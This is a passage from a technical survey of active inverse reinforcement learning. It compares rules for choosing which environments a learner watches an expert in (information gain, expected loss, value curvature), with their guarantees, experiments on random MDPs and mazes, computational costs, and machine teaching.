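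$$\text{EIG}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P(R \mid D)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R,E}\big[\log P(\tau \mid R,E) - \log P(\tau \mid E,D)\big].$$

To estimate the gain from watching the expert in $E$, the learner samples rewards from the posterior, works out how a Boltzmann-rational expert with each reward would act in $E$, and simulates demonstrations. It then compares each demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. The gain is large if different rewards lead to clearly different behaviour.

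Choosing environments by expected information gain is better than choosing ones in which the expert's actions are hard to predict. An earlier method looked for unpredictable actions, and it failed completely on a grid with a "jail", a square the expert can never leave. All actions in the jail have the same effect, so the expert picks among them at random under every reward. Demonstrations that start there therefore reveal nothing about the reward, and their expected information gain is zero, but the earlier method kept selecting them.

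Bajgar and colleagues varied only the starting square in their experiments. Their criterion beat random choice and the earlier method on two kinds of grid. The formula also applies to choosing between different dynamics, but they did not test this use.

The corridors show how information and expected loss can lead to different choices. After ten "lefts" in environment 1, a learner with $\beta = 5$ gives "A only" a probability of 0.969 and "both" 0.031. The table shows how each possible environment for the next trip scores under the two rules.

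| Environment for the next trip | Expected loss of the learner's best plan | Expected information from one trip (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Environment 2, with A closed off | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Corridors with swapped lengths | 0.005 | 0.079 |
| Both corridors closed off | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Both rules prefer the corridors with swapped lengths, where B is one step away and A is three. They disagree if only environments 1 and 2 are available. Going right in environment 2 is safe even if the learner doubts that B is worth anything, so the learner has almost nothing to lose in either environment. Under the expected-loss rule, it then has almost no reason to keep watching, although it may be 97 percent sure of the wrong reward. Stopping is fine if the learner will act only in these two environments, but the information rule, which gives it a reason to continue, is better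 if it might have to act elsewhere.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the two aims. Its method measures how much information a demonstration is expected to give about whether the learner's planned action in each state is correct, nearly correct or wrong. Once the best action is known, the method doesn't use more demonstrations to find out how much better it is than the others. It too selects starting states rather than dynamics.

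### Information as curvature

Villin and colleagues choose environments without a posterior, and they are the first to prove how quickly the resulting reward becomes good enough to transfer. Their expert is soft-optimal with a known $\beta$ and acts for a fixed number of steps. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks an environment from a given set and sees $m$ demonstrations there. The goal is to limit the learner's loss in the worst environment in the set.

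They measure the information that an environment provides by the curvature of its optimal value:

$$H_E(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_E(\theta).$$

The curvature in a given direction measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment would respond if the reward weights changed in that direction. It is zero for any part of the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in that environment.

For a single choice between two options, the curvature is easy to calculate. If the expert takes one option with probability $p$, and the options differ by $\Delta$ in their discounted features, the curvature matrix is

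$$H_E = \beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

In the corridors, $\Delta$ is $(0.9, -0.729)$ in environment 1 and $(0, 0.729)$ in environment 2, so each environment has zero curvature in a direction that we can learn about from the other.

Let $H_k$ be the sum of the curvatures over the first $k$ rounds. The information gain of an environment is

$$g_k(E) = \max_v \frac{v^{\top} H_E\, v}{v^{\top} H_k\, v},$$

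where $v$ runs over the directions that at least one environment on the menu can reveal. The gain is large if the environment is informative about something that the earlier demonstrations hardly revealed. In each round, the learner picks the environment with the largest gain. With only environments 1 and 2 on the menu, after $n_1$ trips in one and $n_2$ in the other, the gains are $1/n_1$ and $1/n_2$. The learner therefore always picks the one it has visited less.

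Villin and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the learner's loss in environment $E$ is at most $g_k(E)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment where there is most left to learn.

The curvature depends on the true reward, through $p$ in the formula above, but the learner has only an estimate of that reward. The learner therefore begins with a warm-up phase, cycling through the whole menu (a round-robin) until its estimate is reliable. It then starts to select environments by their gain.

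### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and $m$ is not too large. Then, apart from logarithmic factors, the loss in the worst environment on the menu is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d_*\, d_U}{nm}.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the menu can reveal, and $d_*$ is a related number that also depends on the randomness of the demonstrations. The loss shrinks in proportion to the total number of demonstrations, $nm$, and doesn't depend explicitly on the size of the menu. If the learner cycles through the menu instead, the number of environments replaces $d_U$ in the guarantee. A menu with thousands of similar environments would then make the guarantee much weaker, because most of the demonstrations would be redundant.

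In an environment outside the menu, the loss can include a second term that doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. This term comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but in no environment on the menu. For example, if the menu contains only environment 1, the learner can't find out $R(B)$, so it may always do badly in environment 2. Only a better menu can remove this term. A wrong $\beta$ adds another permanent error.

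The theorem has little bearing on the experiments in the same paper. With 100-step demonstrations and one demonstration per round, the warm-up given by the paper's formula would take billions of rounds in the maze task, but the experiments had only 100 rounds. The guarantee is also better than the one for cycling only if there are more than $d_U$ environments, and no menu in the experiments had that many. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the required warm-up is very conservative, and they set it to a third of the rounds instead.

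### Tests on 1,000 unseen environments

Villin and colleagues built menus of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In a "uniformly diverse" menu, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts. In an "arbitrarily diverse" menu, some environments were close to the others and some were very different. The researchers gave each learner 100 demonstrations, measured its largest loss across 1,000 environments outside the menu, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

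| Method | Uniformly diverse menu | Arbitrarily diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Largest information gain after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Largest expected loss (Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through the menu | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The losses are multiplied by 100. When the available environments were uniformly diverse, careful selection made little difference, and the information rule chose them about equally often. The rule helped much more with the other set, where it mostly chose environments from which rewards transferred well to the rest, and the one that differed most from all the others. Cycling through that set did hardly better than copying the expert in a single environment.

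The warm-up made the results worse. On the arbitrarily diverse menus, the learner's worst loss on the menu itself rose steadily as the warm-up took up more of the rounds. Spending a third of the rounds on it raised this loss by about 15 percent, and cycling for all of them roughly tripled it. A learner with no data can't estimate the curvatures well, but even poor estimates point it towards environments it hasn't tried, which may be all it needs at first.

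The second task had 100 mazes on a grid of 49 squares, with three goals of unknown value. The expert earned a reward by waiting at a goal. Without a warm-up, the information rule needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The rule also did better with menus of 5 and 20 mazes.

They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using the curvatures for an expert with no preferences. This worked almost as well on the random environments, but it did worse than cycling in the mazes, where the learner has to base its choices on what it has already observed.

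These results depend on experts that fit the model exactly. All of them were simulated, soft-optimal and had the $\beta$ that the learner assumed.

### Why unsolvable mazes were informative

About a third of the mazes had walls that cut the expert off from every goal. Buening and colleagues wrote that such environments "yield no information at all" and designed their rule to avoid them, but Villin and colleagues' rule often chose them.

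In an unsolvable maze, a soft-optimal expert can gain only entropy, so it picks its actions uniformly at random. If one reachable square were better than the others, the expert would go there more often. Uniform behaviour therefore shows that all the reachable squares and actions have the same reward. This is a lot of information for the learner in this experiment, which started with 245 unknown values, one for each pair of square and action. It also helps with transfer, because a learner that wrongly assigns a reward to an ordinary square may stop there in a new maze instead of going to a goal.

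The factor $p(1-p)$ in the curvature helps explain why these mazes scored so highly. It is largest when the expert is indifferent, which is when a small difference in reward changes its choices most. In environment 2 of the corridors, with $\beta = 5$, one trip reveals ten times as much about $R(B)$ if B is worth 0 as if B is worth 1. In the mazes, an expert who can reach a goal goes straight there and waits, and its choices are nearly certain, while one who can't reach a goal wanders for all 100 steps, and its choice at almost every step is sensitive to the rewards.

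Buening and colleagues would be right if the expert were perfect. Such an expert has no reason to choose randomly between equally good actions. It might always turn left, or walk in circles, and the learner couldn't conclude anything from this. Villin and colleagues exclude perfect experts from their theory for a similar reason. A Boltzmann-rational expert, however, would also choose its actions uniformly at random in an unsolvable maze, so Buening and colleagues' Bayesian learner could have learned from the mazes too. The maze only has to leave the expert room to move, because an expert confined to a single square, as in the jail, can't show a preference for one square over another.

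People are unlikely to choose their moves uniformly at random in a maze with no reachable goal. They may explore, give up or try to work out what the experimenter wants. A learner that expects uniform behaviour would interpret any habit, such as following the left-hand wall, as a preference for certain squares. Solvable environments are probably a safer choice with human experts, even if they are less informative in theory.

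### What the rules cost to compute

The rules also need very different amounts of planning, which often takes up most of the computing time.

| Rule | Expert it assumes | Planning problems to solve for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest guaranteed cut in volume (Amin and Singh) | Perfect | Every sampled reward in every candidate environment |
| Largest expected loss (Buening and colleagues) | Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal | Every sampled or earlier reward estimate in every candidate environment |
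| Largest expected information (Bajgar and colleagues) | Boltzmann-rational | Every sampled reward in every candidate environment, plus simulated demonstrations |
| Largest gain in curvature (Villin and colleagues) | Soft-optimal | One reward estimate in every candidate environment |

The curvature rule needs the least computation because it relies on a single estimate and can reuse policies the learner already computed while fitting the reward. For the adversarial version of the expected-loss rule, the total number of planning problems grows with the square of the number of rounds. Buening and colleagues suggest considering only a random subset of the available environments each time. The extra computation may still be worthwhile if one demonstration takes an expert an hour.

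### When a teacher chooses

A teacher who already knows the reward can choose the environments for the learner. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies how to convey the reward with as little feedback as possible. The teacher can give demonstrations, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or stop the learner partway through one. If the teacher makes no mistakes, all of these reduce to statements that one trajectory is at least as good as another. Each statement is a linear inequality that rules out some possible reward weights.

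Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching first picks environments greedily, so that each adds inequalities that the previous ones couldn't provide. It then looks within them for feedback that takes little effort to give. With the same budget, learners taught this way lost much less reward in new environments than learners whose teacher spread the feedback uniformly.

The best kind of feedback depends on how much is available. With five pieces of feedback in one environment, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each demonstration implies that the chosen path is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set. If there are three corridors, a perfect demonstrator shows only which is best, while comparisons can also rank the other two. Neither kind removes the need for several environments.

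Choosing environments is easier for a teacher who knows the reward than for a learner, because the teacher can work out in advance what each demonstration will rule out. The learner has to average over the rewards it can't yet tell apart, or prepare for the worst of them. But a teacher who could write down the exact reward weights could simply give them to the learner. Choosing environments with a known reward is more useful for finding out how few demonstrations could be enough, which gives a standard for judging selection rules that don't require the reward.
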